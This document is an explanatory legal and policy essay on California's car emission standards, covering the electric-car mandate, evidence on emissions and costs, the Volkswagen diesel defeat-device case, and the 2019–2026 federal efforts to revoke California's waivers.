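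The board weakened the requirement in stages. In 1996 it dropped the targets for 1998 through 2002. In exchange, seven carmakers agreed to put more than 1,800 electric cars on the road in demonstration programs and to sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide before federal law could require them. The board then let companies meet most of the 2003 target with very clean gasoline cars and hybrids. After carmakers and dealers sued and won a preliminary injunction in 2002, the board settled by letting large companies meet much of their obligation with a total of about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008.

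General Motors alone spent an estimated $1 billion on the mandate, compared with about $6.5 billion on all its research and development in 2004. The National Research Council concluded that the electric cars California had envisioned appeared to have failed, partly because the rule had in effect specified a technology. The council still thought the experiment supported letting one state take such risks, since the cost fell on a small part of the national market. The battery research also helped carmakers build hybrids, although the board had at first refused to give hybrids credit under the mandate.

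That verdict dates from 2006. Carmakers have since sold millions of electric cars, so the board seems to have been right about the technology but roughly two decades too early. It is unclear how much the mandate contributed to those sales. Even if it helped, carmakers that spent heavily in the 1990s on cars nobody could sell at a profit would have little reason to welcome it.

### What the standards did to emissions

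The fall in car pollution since the 1960s is among the largest of any industry. Jacobsen and colleagues assembled test results for new American cars and light trucks from 1957 to 2020 and found that emissions per mile of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides each fell by more than 99 percent. The average new car emitted 83 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the 1960s and half a gram in 2020. Carbon dioxide, which the exhaust standards did not limit, fell by only 55 percent between 1957 and 2017.

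California limited exhaust emissions two years before the federal government did, which helps show whether regulation made cars cleaner. If improving technology alone were the cause, emissions should have fallen everywhere at about the same time. Jacobsen and colleagues used tests of about 1,000 vehicles in five cities, from model years 1957 to 1971. Emissions were fairly flat before regulation. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions fell in 1966 for cars sold in California, when the state's limits began, and in 1968 for cars sold elsewhere, when the federal limits began. Emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, which had no limits yet, rose slightly.

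From these data, they estimate that a 10 percent tighter standard reduced emissions by about 8 percent. This figure depends partly on comparing regulated pollutants with unregulated ones. When they compared only California cars with other cars, one pollutant at a time, the estimated reduction was about 5 percent for carbon monoxide and about 2 percent for hydrocarbons, and the hydrocarbon estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. California was only two years ahead, which limits what this comparison can show.

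Evidence from later decades strengthens this conclusion. In the 1990s federal limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons tightened more for trucks than for cars, and truck emissions also fell more. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the standards caused between 50 and 100 percent of the long decline in emissions. They argue convincingly that the market would not have produced the decline alone, because cleaner exhaust does not make a car nicer to drive and buyers have had almost no way to find out how much a model pollutes.

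The standards also seem to have encouraged invention. Jacobsen and colleagues cite research that found more patents and technical papers on emission controls after the government announced new limits. Lawsuits had a similar effect on safety patents for medical devices, but the advantage of a standard is that every company knows in advance what it must achieve.

Jacobsen and colleagues estimate benefits of 10 to 15 times the cost for the federal standards that began in 2004, which drew heavily on California's program. Introducing them a year earlier would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion, so a state can produce large benefits by bringing forward a good national standard by even a year or two.

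Exhaust standards are still an expensive way to clean the air, because they apply mainly to new cars. Vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old cause most of the pollution, and raising the price of new cars encourages people to keep old ones longer. Jacobsen and colleagues calculate that changing annual registration fees to reflect how much each vehicle pollutes would bring gains of around $300 billion. States set those fees and need no waiver to change them, but most charge more for newer, cleaner cars.

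### What a second standard costs

Cost estimates for California's rules have varied with who made them. In 1990 the board predicted that its low-emission standards would add an average of $170 to the cost of a car, compared with the federal standards. A 1994 estimate from the carmakers' side was $788. After the cars went into production, the board's staff calculated $120. The board's forecast was too high for a six-cylinder Toyota Camry ($137, against an actual $79) and slightly too low for an eight-cylinder Ford Crown Victoria ($139, against $152).

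The cost figures from after production began come from the board, which was checking its own forecast, and carmakers keep their cost data secret. Even so, the conclusion would change only if the industry's forecast were much more accurate than the board's, and the National Research Council judged the board's more accurate. The board predicted the cost of electric cars far less accurately, which suggests that regulators predict the cost of improving a familiar technology better than the cost of replacing it.

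All these figures measure the cost of building a cleaner car. Having two standards creates separate costs, because manufacturers must design, certify and distribute two versions of a model and dealers near state borders must stock both. The National Research Council could not quantify these costs and asked for a full study.

In 1991, the members of a regional ozone commission in the Northeast pledged to adopt California's low-emission program. Two years later, carmakers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in every state except California if the northeastern states gave up the California program. The EPA completed the deal in 1998, although Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to take part. The cleaner cars reached the Northeast in 1999 and the rest of the country in 2001.

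The National Research Council took the carmakers' offer as proof that two standards impose a substantial burden. The offer is good evidence but an imprecise measure of that burden, because the carmakers especially wanted to stop the electric car mandate from spreading. They may have made the offer to avoid that one very costly rule rather than to avoid having two standards.

Drivers outside California probably pay part of the cost of California's emission rules. One carmaker told the council's committee that it had to charge the same price for two cars that looked identical and differed only in their emission equipment. If so, companies either spread the cost of the California version over buyers elsewhere or accept lower profits. Another company said that customers in a region with stricter rules do accept higher prices. The committee could not determine who paid what.

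### The industry's objections and California's influence on federal rules

Carmakers have a fair complaint about who sets emission standards. California's board routinely counts only the costs its standards impose in California, although other states may copy the standards. Those states also have a reason to favor rules whose costs fall on companies elsewhere. When Massachusetts adopted the California program, its environment secretary, Susan Tierney, called it "a jobs issue for Massachusetts". Tierney said any pollution cuts the state did not get from cars would have to come from a sector where jobs were at stake.

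Carmakers also objected that a failed mandate does more damage with each state that copies it. Some rules also suited the other states badly. The batteries of the 1990s lost range in cold weather, so an electric car that was marginal in Los Angeles would have been worse in Boston. A carmaker that met the sales average in California could miss it in a state whose residents bought a different mix of cars. New York and Massachusetts announced that they would not enforce the average at first, but carmakers had to calculate compliance separately for each state that did. Because of this problem, the National Research Council encouraged the northeastern states to use one regional average.

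By 2006 the industry could also argue that California's separate standard achieved little, because the federal standards of 2004 and California's equivalent both cut emissions by more than 95 percent. Northeastern regulators replied that the gap between the two would widen again, because California's program called for further tightening and no further federal standard was planned. They had reason to expect this, since the EPA had historically issued new car standards only when Congress directed or authorized it to.

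The National Research Council was well placed to weigh these arguments, since critics of California's rules had requested its review. The Los Angeles Times' *Challenge to State's Clean-Air Rules Rebuffed* reports that Senator Kit Bond of Missouri persuaded Congress to order the review in 2003, saying that the country's largest maker of lawn mower engines was threatening to move 22,000 jobs overseas because of the state's requirements. The council's committee concluded that California's program had been beneficial overall, despite the extra cost and complexity, and that the state should continue it. Its members could not agree on whether the EPA should have a say when other states copy California's rules.

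Ann Carlson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives the fullest defense of the arrangement. Carlson's 2009 article *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* describes how Congress made California a second regulator of car emissions, and how the state and federal governments then took turns building on each other's work. On this view, California's influence on national policy matters more than the difference between the two standards in any given year.

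The dates fit Carlson's account. The years below are model years.

| California requirement | First in California | Similar federal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Crankcase controls | 1963 | 1968 |
| Limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in exhaust | 1966 | 1968 |
| Nitrogen oxides at 2.0 grams per mile | 1974 | 1977 |
| Hydrocarbons at 0.41 grams per mile | 1977 | 1980 |
| Nitrogen oxides cut by a further 43 percent | 1989 | 1994 |
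| Low-emission vehicle program | 1994 | 1999 in the Northeast, 2001 nationwide |
| Same limits for sport utility vehicles and pickups as for cars | 2004 | 2004, with a slower phase-in |

The National Research Council adapted most of this comparison from material that California's own regulator supplied, and the comparison leaves out areas where the EPA led, such as heavy diesel trucks. The order of events also doesn't prove that the federal government would have done less without California. The low-emission program is the most persuasive case, because Congress had forbidden the EPA to tighten its car standards before the 2004 model year. Cleaner cars arrived nationwide three years sooner because carmakers offered them, which they did because section 177 let other states adopt California's rules.

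The EPA had to estimate the national benefits and costs of a major rule and submit it to the White House budget office for review, which made its standards slower to issue but better documented. California's board could change a rule by a vote at a public meeting, as it did repeatedly with the electric car mandate. The EPA relied partly on the board's tests and cost estimates when it wrote its standards for 2004.

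California could play this role because it had the money and expertise. In the mid-2000s, its state and local agencies spent about $550 million a year on air quality, compared with about $660 million for the EPA's national air program. States that joined California mostly relied on the board's engineering and cost estimates. Congress had based the exemption on whether a state had acted before a certain date in 1966, and the state that qualified happened to have the resources to regulate.

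## The Volkswagen diesel fraud and who may punish it

California's regulator had its own laboratory and could refuse to approve a new car. Both mattered in 2014 and 2015, when Volkswagen's diesels proved far dirtier on the road than in official tests. The fraud cost the company more than $20 billion in the United States and led to a dispute over whether anyone besides the EPA may punish a carmaker for cheating on emissions.

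### How the defeat device worked

Starting with 2007 models, carmakers had to meet a stricter federal limit on nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen concluded that some of its diesels could not meet it and still perform well enough to attract buyers. In *In re Volkswagen "Clean Diesel" Marketing, Sales Practices, and Products Liability Litigation*, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2020) based her account of what followed on facts the company admitted when it pleaded guilty to federal crimes.

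Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a machine that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. From 2006, Volkswagen employees developed software that detected when a car was on one. The software ran the emission controls at full strength during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 35 times the federal limit. During a test, models with a larger engine injected more of a fluid that reduces nitrogen oxides than they did in normal driving. Federal law bans such software, which it calls a defeat device.

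Volkswagen installed the software in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States between 2009 and 2015, and in nearly 11 million worldwide, according to Insurance Journal's *VW Pays $3.5M to Settle Diesel Emissions Claims with Ohio* (2022). The company advertised the cars as "clean diesel". The EPA relied on Volkswagen's test results and certified the cars every year.

Around 2012, owners of the cars with smaller engines began to report hardware failures. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained exhaust systems that could not run cleanly for long. They wrote an update that started the car in its dirtier mode, and another that checked whether the steering wheel was moving, because cars are not steered on a dynamometer. The company installed the updates in new cars. It also installed them in cars it had already sold, during recalls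 and routine maintenance, and told owners and the EPA that the updates would make the cars run better.

### How regulators found out

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, raised questions about Volkswagen's diesel emissions on the road. In road tests, some of the cars emitted up to about 40 times the limit. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports high emissions from both older and newer models, even though they used different technologies to remove nitrogen oxides.

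After the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) began to investigate, Volkswagen spent the next year blaming technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, according to the EPA's notice of violation. In December 2014 the company began a voluntary recall, which it presented as the fix. CARB tested the recalled cars in its laboratory and on the road, found little improvement, and kept testing until it had ruled out the company's explanations. The two agencies then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a satisfactory answer.

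Volkswagen admitted the deception to both agencies on September 3, 2015. The pressure came from the threat to its new models and also from a whistleblower, who had told federal regulators about the device in August.

California did much of the technical work. CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen on November 2 that it had tested an Audi and a Volkswagen with the larger 3.0-liter engine, using unusual driving cycles designed to catch a defeat device, and had found the same behavior. The EPA issued its own notice that day. CARB later announced that Volkswagen and Audi had told the two regulators the problem extended to every 3.0-liter diesel from model years 2009 through 2016. California also used its own authority to reject Volkswagen's first plan for fixing the 2.0-liter cars. CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* says the rejection allowed for a wider range of remedies.

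The federal government had powers that California lacked. It could enforce the law over cars in every state, and it brought the criminal case. The EPA also changed its testing. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* describes an EPA letter telling manufacturers that the agency was adding checks to find defeat devices.

### Where the money went

Most of the money went to car owners. In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion. According to the EPA, up to $10.03 billion of that was for buying back nearly 500,000 cars or otherwise compensating their owners. The other $4.7 billion was for reducing pollution and investing in cleaner vehicles. Owners of cars with the larger engine got a separate settlement worth between $1.2 billion and $4.04 billion. Bosch, which supplied the software, paid $327.5 million, according to *Volkswagen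 “Clean Diesel” Emissions Fraud Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents consumers. Volkswagen also paid the federal government a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.45 billion in civil penalties.

Volkswagen paid $2.9 billion into a national environmental trust, according to the Missouri Department of Natural Resources, and states drew on the trust for projects to reduce pollution. The company also paid $603 million to 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico to settle claims under their consumer protection laws. In March 2017, ten states jointly settled further claims for $157.4 million, which Automotive Fleet's *VW Settles State Diesel Claims for $157M* (2017) lists by state. All ten were section 177 states, so Volkswagen had violated their own standards for new cars.

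Other states had no such standards. But the federal plea agreement did not protect Volkswagen from state and local governments, and several of them sued for penalties under laws against tampering with emission controls.

### Penalties before and after the sale

Wyoming was the first to try to penalize Volkswagen. In 2017 Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed its suit because the suit concerned software in new cars, and section 209 of the Clean Air Act bars states from enforcing their own emission standards for new cars. Hillsborough County in Florida and Salt Lake County in Utah then amended their complaints to include the updates that Volkswagen had installed after selling the cars. The counties' rules allowed fines of up to $5,000 per violation per day. Breyer dismissed those suits too, reasoning that Congress wanted only the EPA to deal with software changes across a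 whole model line.

The Ninth Circuit reversed part of that decision in 2020. Judge Ikuta agreed that the counties could not punish the original installation. A rule against disabling emission equipment is a standard for that equipment, so the Clean Air Act preempts it for new cars. But the statute defines a vehicle as new until it reaches its first buyer, and a savings clause preserves the states' power to regulate vehicles in use. Nearly every state has a law against tampering. A county could therefore fine Volkswagen for the later updates, just as it could fine a local mechanic who disconnects a customer's emission controls.

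Volkswagen argued that Congress had capped federal penalties and told the EPA how to set them, and that local fines would upset this balance. It relied on the *Garmon* line of labor cases, which treated state-court damages as a form of regulation. Judge Ikuta answered that those cases apply a special rule for labor law, while the Clean Air Act makes the states partners in enforcement. She conceded that the result could be "staggering liability" but said courts could not give the company a release it had failed to negotiate.

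The Ohio Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2021 about some of the roughly 14,000 affected cars in that state. In *State ex rel. Yost v. Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft*, Justice Patrick Fischer (2021) wrote that a state may punish conduct the federal government also punishes. Ohio's law exempted repairs that brought a car into line with federal rules, so a company that obeyed federal law did not risk punishment under it.

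Justice Michael Donnelly dissented. According to Court News Ohio's *State Can Pursue Volkswagen for Emission-Control Tampering Scandal*, he wrote that Ohio had already received $75 million from the national settlement and could now seek up to $1 trillion more for the same misconduct. He feared that a carmaker facing such suits would refuse to admit anything to the EPA or would go bankrupt before it could pay. His concern about admissions is reasonable, since Volkswagen had agreed in its plea never to contest the facts it admitted. But Volkswagen settled with the EPA even though states had kept their right to sue, and it had confessed in 2015 only when it ran out of explanations.

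The federal government sided with the counties. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2021) pointed out that carmakers had carried out more than 800 voluntary emission recalls in a decade without needing the EPA's approval, so a fine for a bad update would rarely contradict a federal decision. But it said that federal law probably would preempt at least some claims over updates that the EPA had required or approved, and that a state could not impose its own emission standard the moment a buyer drove a new car away.

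The Alabama Supreme Court ruled for Volkswagen in 2018, mostly by quoting Judge Breyer's opinion, which the Ninth Circuit later reversed. Appeals courts in Minnesota and Tennessee also ruled for the company. In November 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Volkswagen's appeals from the Ninth Circuit and from Ohio, leaving the disagreement among the courts in place.

The counties still lost. In June 2023 Breyer ruled for Volkswagen without a trial, finding that the updates had reduced emissions, according to the Daily Journal's *Volkswagen wins summary judgment on updates to 'defeat devices'* (2023). The counties had alleged that the updates increased emissions. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, they could punish an update only if it made an in-use car's emissions worse, and the cars had been polluting badly since they left the factory.

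Ohio settled with Volkswagen in January 2022 for $3.5 million, or about $250 per affected car. Volkswagen had told the courts that the state's claims could reach $350 million a day. Illinois also got $3.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *VW to Pay $3.5 Million to Resolve Illinois Diesel Lawsuit* (2021), and Texas got far more, in a deal reported in DW's *Dieselgate* (2023).

| Government | Main basis of the claim | Result |
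|---|---|---|
| 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico | Consumer protection laws | $603 million |
| Ten states with California's standards | Environmental and consumer laws | $157.4 million |
| Texas | State laws, over the manipulated tests | $85 million, agreed in principle |
| Illinois | Environmental laws | $3.5 million |
| Ohio | Tampering after sale | $3.5 million |
| New Hampshire and Montana | Environmental laws, including tampering | $1.5 million together |
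| Hillsborough and Salt Lake counties | Tampering after sale | Lost in 2023 |

The last five rows add up to less than half a percent of what Volkswagen paid in the United States. The possible fines were large enough that carmakers reasonably feared local penalties would far exceed a federal settlement, but nothing like that happened.

### Fraud suits by buyers

Volkswagen's customers settled before any appeals court had to decide whether federal law preempted their claims, but buyers of other diesels have had to litigate the question. In *Fenner v. General Motors*, owners of Duramax pickups said that General Motors and Bosch had sold the trucks as "clean diesel" when they emitted much more pollution than the advertising implied. A trial judge held that the Clean Air Act preempted the owners' claims under state fraud and consumer protection laws. In August 2024 the Sixth Circuit reversed by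 two votes to one, but it rejected a separate federal racketeering claim because the owners had not bought directly from the defendants, according to the opinion reproduced in Hall Approved's *Andrei Fenner v. General Motors, LLC*.

A year earlier the same court had blocked a suit against Ford over fuel economy figures, because the EPA had accepted those figures and a jury would have had to second-guess the agency. The difference is whether a buyer's case depends on the federal regulator having made a mistake. Judge Raymond Kethledge, who dissented in *Fenner v. General Motors*, thought that claims like the truck owners' conflicted with federal law. He wanted the full court to rehear the case, but it declined in November 2024. Judge Karen Nelson Moore, concurring in *Fenner*, wrote that *Buckman*, the 2001 decision on deceiving the FDA, blocks only claims that would not exist without the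 fraud on the agency, whereas a duty not to lie to customers would exist even without the EPA.

Industry lawyers have warned of uncertainty and differing state standards. The Sixth Circuit later had to assess the theories in one lawsuit separately, and in August 2025 it revived some of the claims that Dodge Ram owners had brought against the trucks' manufacturer and Cummins, the engine maker. Bloomberg Law's *Dodge Ram Consumers Revive Fraud Claims Against FCA, Cummins* (2025) reports that the surviving claims were based on what the companies had told the public and did not rely on federal standards.

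A buyer in the Sixth Circuit's states can sue over a false advertisement but probably cannot ask a jury to decide that a car the EPA approved should have been rejected. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on Roundup does not obviously change this, because the Clean Air Act's preemption clause does not mention labels or advertising.

State attorneys general have the same option. In December 2025 Mercedes-Benz agreed to pay $149.6 million over defeat devices in more than 211,000 diesel cars and vans. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah announces nearly $150 million settlement with Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC* (2025), a coalition of 50 states had accused the company of deceptive marketing. Ordinary consumer protection law has brought states much more money than laws specific to emission controls, and it also works for states that never adopted California's standards.

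### What the second regulator added

Private researchers, not California regulators, supplied the first lead on Volkswagen's fraud. California had approved the cars, and for about six years California and federal regulators looked at the same model lines and missed the fraud because both relied on a standard laboratory test that the software could recognize. A second regulator that repeats the first one's test adds little protection against a product built to pass it.

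The researchers could find the problem because anyone could get one of these cars and measure its exhaust on a road. But they could not make Volkswagen explain the results, and the company put off the regulators for more than a year after the university's findings. Resolving the matter took a laboratory that could test each excuse and an agency that could keep next year's models off the market. California and the EPA each had both, so it is hard to know what would have happened without California. The EPA might have reached the same answer alone, perhaps later.

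The argument for a second enforcer therefore depends on what happens when the first is slow or has other priorities. The FDA was slow to review surgical staplers, and no state had the authority to test the devices or block their sale. California and the EPA cooperated throughout the Volkswagen case, so it doesn't show how California would have fared against an unwilling EPA. But California's regulator did choose its own tests, and it found cheating in a second group of engines that the company had not yet admitted.

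Few states could do this. Ohio and the Florida and Utah counties sued over a fraud that others had discovered, and relied on what Volkswagen had already admitted. Their suits could increase the punishment but not the chance of detection, which a company planning to cheat has most reason to worry about. A federal law barring those suits would have done the public little harm in this case, but one that closed California's laboratory or took away the state's power to refuse approval would have removed the regulator that did much of the testing.

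## The attempts to end California's exemption, 2008 to 2026

California and the EPA worked together against Volkswagen in 2015. In 2019 the EPA withdrew part of the state's authority over new cars, and in 2025 Congress repealed three more of California's waivers. Most of these disputes concerned greenhouse gases, which nobody regulated when Congress wrote the exemption to address Los Angeles smog.

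### Four administrations and one kind of rule

In 2002 California's legislature ordered limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and in 2005 the state asked the EPA for a waiver. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that the EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and refused only one in full. That refusal came in March 2008, under President George W. Bush, when the EPA found that California did not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The EPA reasoned that carbon dioxide, unlike smog, spreads through the whole atmosphere, so California's cars did not cause the state a special climate problem. It also said that warming would not harm California very differently from other states.

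The Obama administration reversed the denial in July 2009. It said opponents of a waiver had to prove that California's conditions were not compelling, and they had not. It accepted evidence that warming would worsen the state's ozone, reduce its water supply and increase wildfires. In return, carmakers got what was in effect a single standard for several years, because federal regulators adopted national greenhouse gas standards and California agreed to accept cars that met them.

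In January 2013 the EPA approved a larger package, the Advanced Clean Cars program. It combined limits on smog and greenhouse gases with a quota for zero-emission cars. It aimed to cut carbon dioxide from new cars by 34 percent between the 2016 and 2025 model years.

The first Trump administration withdrew the greenhouse gas and zero-emission parts of that waiver in September 2019. The EPA returned to its 2008 reasoning, and the Department of Transportation added that a 1975 energy law bars states from adopting rules "related to" fuel economy standards. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a limit on carbon dioxide per mile is close to a limit on gallons per mile. The 1975 law has no exception for California, so on this reading the EPA could never have permitted the state's rule, regardless of the Clean Air Act.

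The argument's chemistry is right, but its legal conclusion is doubtful. Federal trial courts in Vermont and California had rejected it in 2007 because the 1975 law tells fuel economy regulators to consider other government emission standards, and the courts thought a California standard with a waiver was one of these.

The Biden administration restored the full waiver in March 2022. It questioned whether the EPA could withdraw a waiver so many years after granting it, and whether the agency had properly considered the effect on California's air. The statute's wording had not changed since 2008, but the EPA had by then applied it to California's greenhouse gas rules five times and reversed its position each time the presidency changed parties.

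### Diamond Alternative Energy and the right to sue

Fuel producers challenged the 2022 decision, but in 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, dismissed their main claim. To sue in federal court, a company must show that a ruling in its favor would probably repair some of the harm it complains of. California's rules applied to carmakers, not refineries, and the court said that carmakers need years to change their product plans. It found nothing in the record to show that they would build different cars if the waiver disappeared.

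The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* in June 2025. It held that the fuel producers could sue because California had written the rules to reduce gasoline use, so striking them down would probably restore at least some lost sales. The justices did not decide whether the waiver was lawful. Since the case returned to the lower court, the EPA has repeatedly obtained delays by saying it might take action that would make a ruling unnecessary.

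The decision matters because the fuel industry has opposed the waivers more consistently than the car industry has. Carmakers can switch to selling electric cars, but that switch reduces refineries' gasoline sales. Companies that a state rule does not regulate can now go to court to have it preempted, even when the companies it does regulate have accepted it.

### How Congress repealed three waivers

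Congress could have ended the exemption by amending the Clean Air Act, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 offers a faster way to cancel new federal regulations. Agencies must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. Congress then generally has 60 days to act, and the Senate can pass a resolution to cancel the rule by simple majority after at most ten hours of debate.

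The Congressional Review Act covers only rules, and it excludes any rule "of particular applicability", meaning one that concerns a named person or body. The EPA had always classified a waiver as an order, a decision on one applicant's case, like the grant of a license. It explained in 2009 that it was applying existing criteria to one state's request. The waiver settled California's rights, and any effect on carmakers or other states followed from other laws. The carmakers' trade association had urged the EPA that year not to treat the proceeding like rulemaking. Oil industry groups also relied on the EPA's position then, but by 2021 the refiners' association was arguing the opposite.

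In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three California waivers as though they were rules under the Congressional Review Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on whether the act applies, had concluded in 2023 that a California waiver was an order, not a rule, and it repeated this in March 2025. The GAO added that even if a waiver were a rule, it would fall outside the act because it would concern only California. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, agreed with the GAO.

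The House passed the repeals anyway, on April 30 and May 1. Several Republican senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian, so the Senate's leaders proposed a new procedural ruling that would let resolutions like these take the fast route. The Senate adopted it on May 21 and then passed all three resolutions by slim majorities. President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

A repeal under the Congressional Review Act is harder to reverse than a withdrawal by the EPA. After a repeal, the agency may not reissue the rule, or issue a new one that is "substantially the same", unless Congress passes a law allowing it. A later administration could therefore undo the 2019 withdrawal through notice and comment, as it did in 2022, but cannot undo the 2025 repeals that way. It is unclear how different a new waiver would have to be, because courts have rarely interpreted "substantially the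 same".

The table lists the waivers that the EPA sent to Congress in 2025 and 2026.

| Waiver | Published | Sent to Congress | Result by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising quota of zero-emission trucks | 2023 | February 2025 | Repealed June 2025 |
| End of new gasoline car sales by 2035 | 2025 | February 2025 | Repealed June 2025 |
| Nitrogen oxide limits for heavy trucks | 2025 | February 2025 | Repealed June 2025 |
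| Greenhouse gas limits for cars from the 2009 model year | 2009 | June 2026 | Protected by injunction |
| Advanced Clean Cars | 2013 | June 2026 | Protected by injunction |
| Restoration of Advanced Clean Cars | 2022 | June 2026 | Protected by injunction |
| Lawn mowers and other small engines | 2025 | June 2026 | Protected by injunction |
| Ships in port | 2023 | July 2026 | Judge ruled the submission improper |
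| Harbor craft | 2025 | July 2026 | Judge ruled the submission improper |

### California's suit over the 2025 repeals

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the repeals. They argue that the EPA had no power to relabel the waivers, and that Congress violated the separation of powers and the states' rights under the Tenth Amendment. The government replied, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law" (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers*, 2025).

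Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the government's motion to dismiss in Oakland on February 19, 2026. *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026) reports that Gilliam saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted but said that California's Tenth Amendment theory "has never actually been applied to invalidate legislation". Robert Stander, a government lawyer, argued that Congress could undoubtedly override the state's rules with an ordinary statute, so reaching the same result by disapproving the waivers was hardly a flagrant violation. Some of the claims also faced "a significant challenge" from an earlier Ninth Circuit decision on the Congressional Review Act, according to *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026).

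Stander's point is hard to answer because Congress passed the resolutions and the president signed them. The states' real complaint is that an ordinary bill could not have won 60 votes in the Senate, but courts seldom police how the Senate applies its own procedures. The case was still pending in early November 2026, and Gilliam expects the appeals court to make the final decision.

### The second round in 2026

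On June 12, 2026, a year after Trump signed the repeals, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including the one from 2009. California sued ten days later, before Congress had voted. That timing made the case easier, because the state was asking a court to correct an agency rather than strike down an act of Congress.

In all four waiver decisions, the EPA stated that the Congressional Review Act did not apply "because this action is not a rule". It later told the court both that it had determined the decisions were rules and that it had merely sent Congress a report, without reclassifying anything. Howell called these explanations "irreconcilable" and wrote that the agency was inviting her to engage in "Orwellian doublethink".

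Whether Howell could hear the case was a closer question. The Congressional Review Act says that no "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it is subject to judicial review. At the August hearing, Howell worried that agencies could "willy-nilly decide" what counts as a rule, but she also asked whether she had jurisdiction (Guillén, 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*). She resolved this using the act's definition of a rule, which comes from the general statute on agency procedure. The EPA could not turn a waiver into a rule for Congress without also turning it into one under that general statute, and courts can review such a change. Otherwise, an agency could escape review by calling any decision a rule and sending it to Congress.

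On September 2 Howell issued a preliminary injunction ordering the EPA to restore the situation that existed before June. Ann Carlson, a law professor who defends California's role as a second regulator, welcomed the ruling in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers*. But she cautioned that it does not bind the court in Oakland, where a judge may be more reluctant to rule the same way because Congress has already acted.

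The administration appealed on September 15. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* that Howell had by then also ruled against submitting the two waivers for ships and harbor craft. In November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the injunction, arguing that Howell had usurped Congress's authority over its own procedures despite the ban on judicial review. That ban is the strongest part of their case, since sending Congress a report looks very much like an "action" under the act. But the injunction binds only the EPA, and no senator was a party to the suit.

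The appeal may matter less than the time limit on a Senate vote. The Senate had expected to vote on some of the four waivers in September but did not, and it has effectively run out of time under its procedures, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*.

### When the federal standard disappears

While it opposed California's rules, the EPA also repealed its own greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit a pollutant from new cars once it finds that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that endangers public health or welfare. The EPA made that finding for greenhouse gases in 2009 and adopted its first vehicle standards for them in 2010. It proposed withdrawing the finding in July 2025, and on February 12, 2026 it withdrew the finding and repealed the standards for cars and trucks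 of every size. Environmental groups sued within a week. The repeal did not cover federal limits on the pollutants that cause smog.

The wording of section 209(a) suggests that states may not fill the gap left by the 2026 repeal. It bars any state standard "relating to" emissions from new cars, whether or not the EPA has a standard. The railroad clause and, as the FDA reads it, the medical device clause displace state rules only where a federal rule applies. If Congress had written section 209(a) that way, the 2026 repeal would have let states regulate greenhouse gases from new cars.

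The states have a reasonable counterargument based on the EPA's own case for the repeal. When it proposed to withdraw the finding, the agency argued that the vehicle section of the act covers pollution that harms people locally or regionally, not global climate change. If Congress never gave the EPA power over greenhouse gases from cars, it is odd to think that Congress meant to take that power from the states. "Emissions" in section 209(a) could then mean only the emissions that the act regulates.

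Supreme Court precedent helps each side a little. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Court held that the Clean Air Act blocked federal common-law suits over carbon dioxide from power plants whether or not the EPA had set limits, because Congress had left the decision to the agency. That reasoning supports continued preemption, but it depends on the agency having the power it now disclaims, and the Court did not decide what happens to state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a family sue over a boat engine with no propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had studied guards and decided not to require them, because that decision was not a federal rule against regulation. But the boating statute's preemption clause, unlike section 209(a), referred to federal regulations.

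Courts will probably apply the broad wording, at least while the act still regulates other emissions from the same cars. States would then need a California waiver to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and the EPA, which grants the waivers, holds that these gases are outside its authority. California's older waivers would be the only basis left for a binding greenhouse gas limit in the country, which helps explain why the EPA sent Congress a seventeen-year-old decision.

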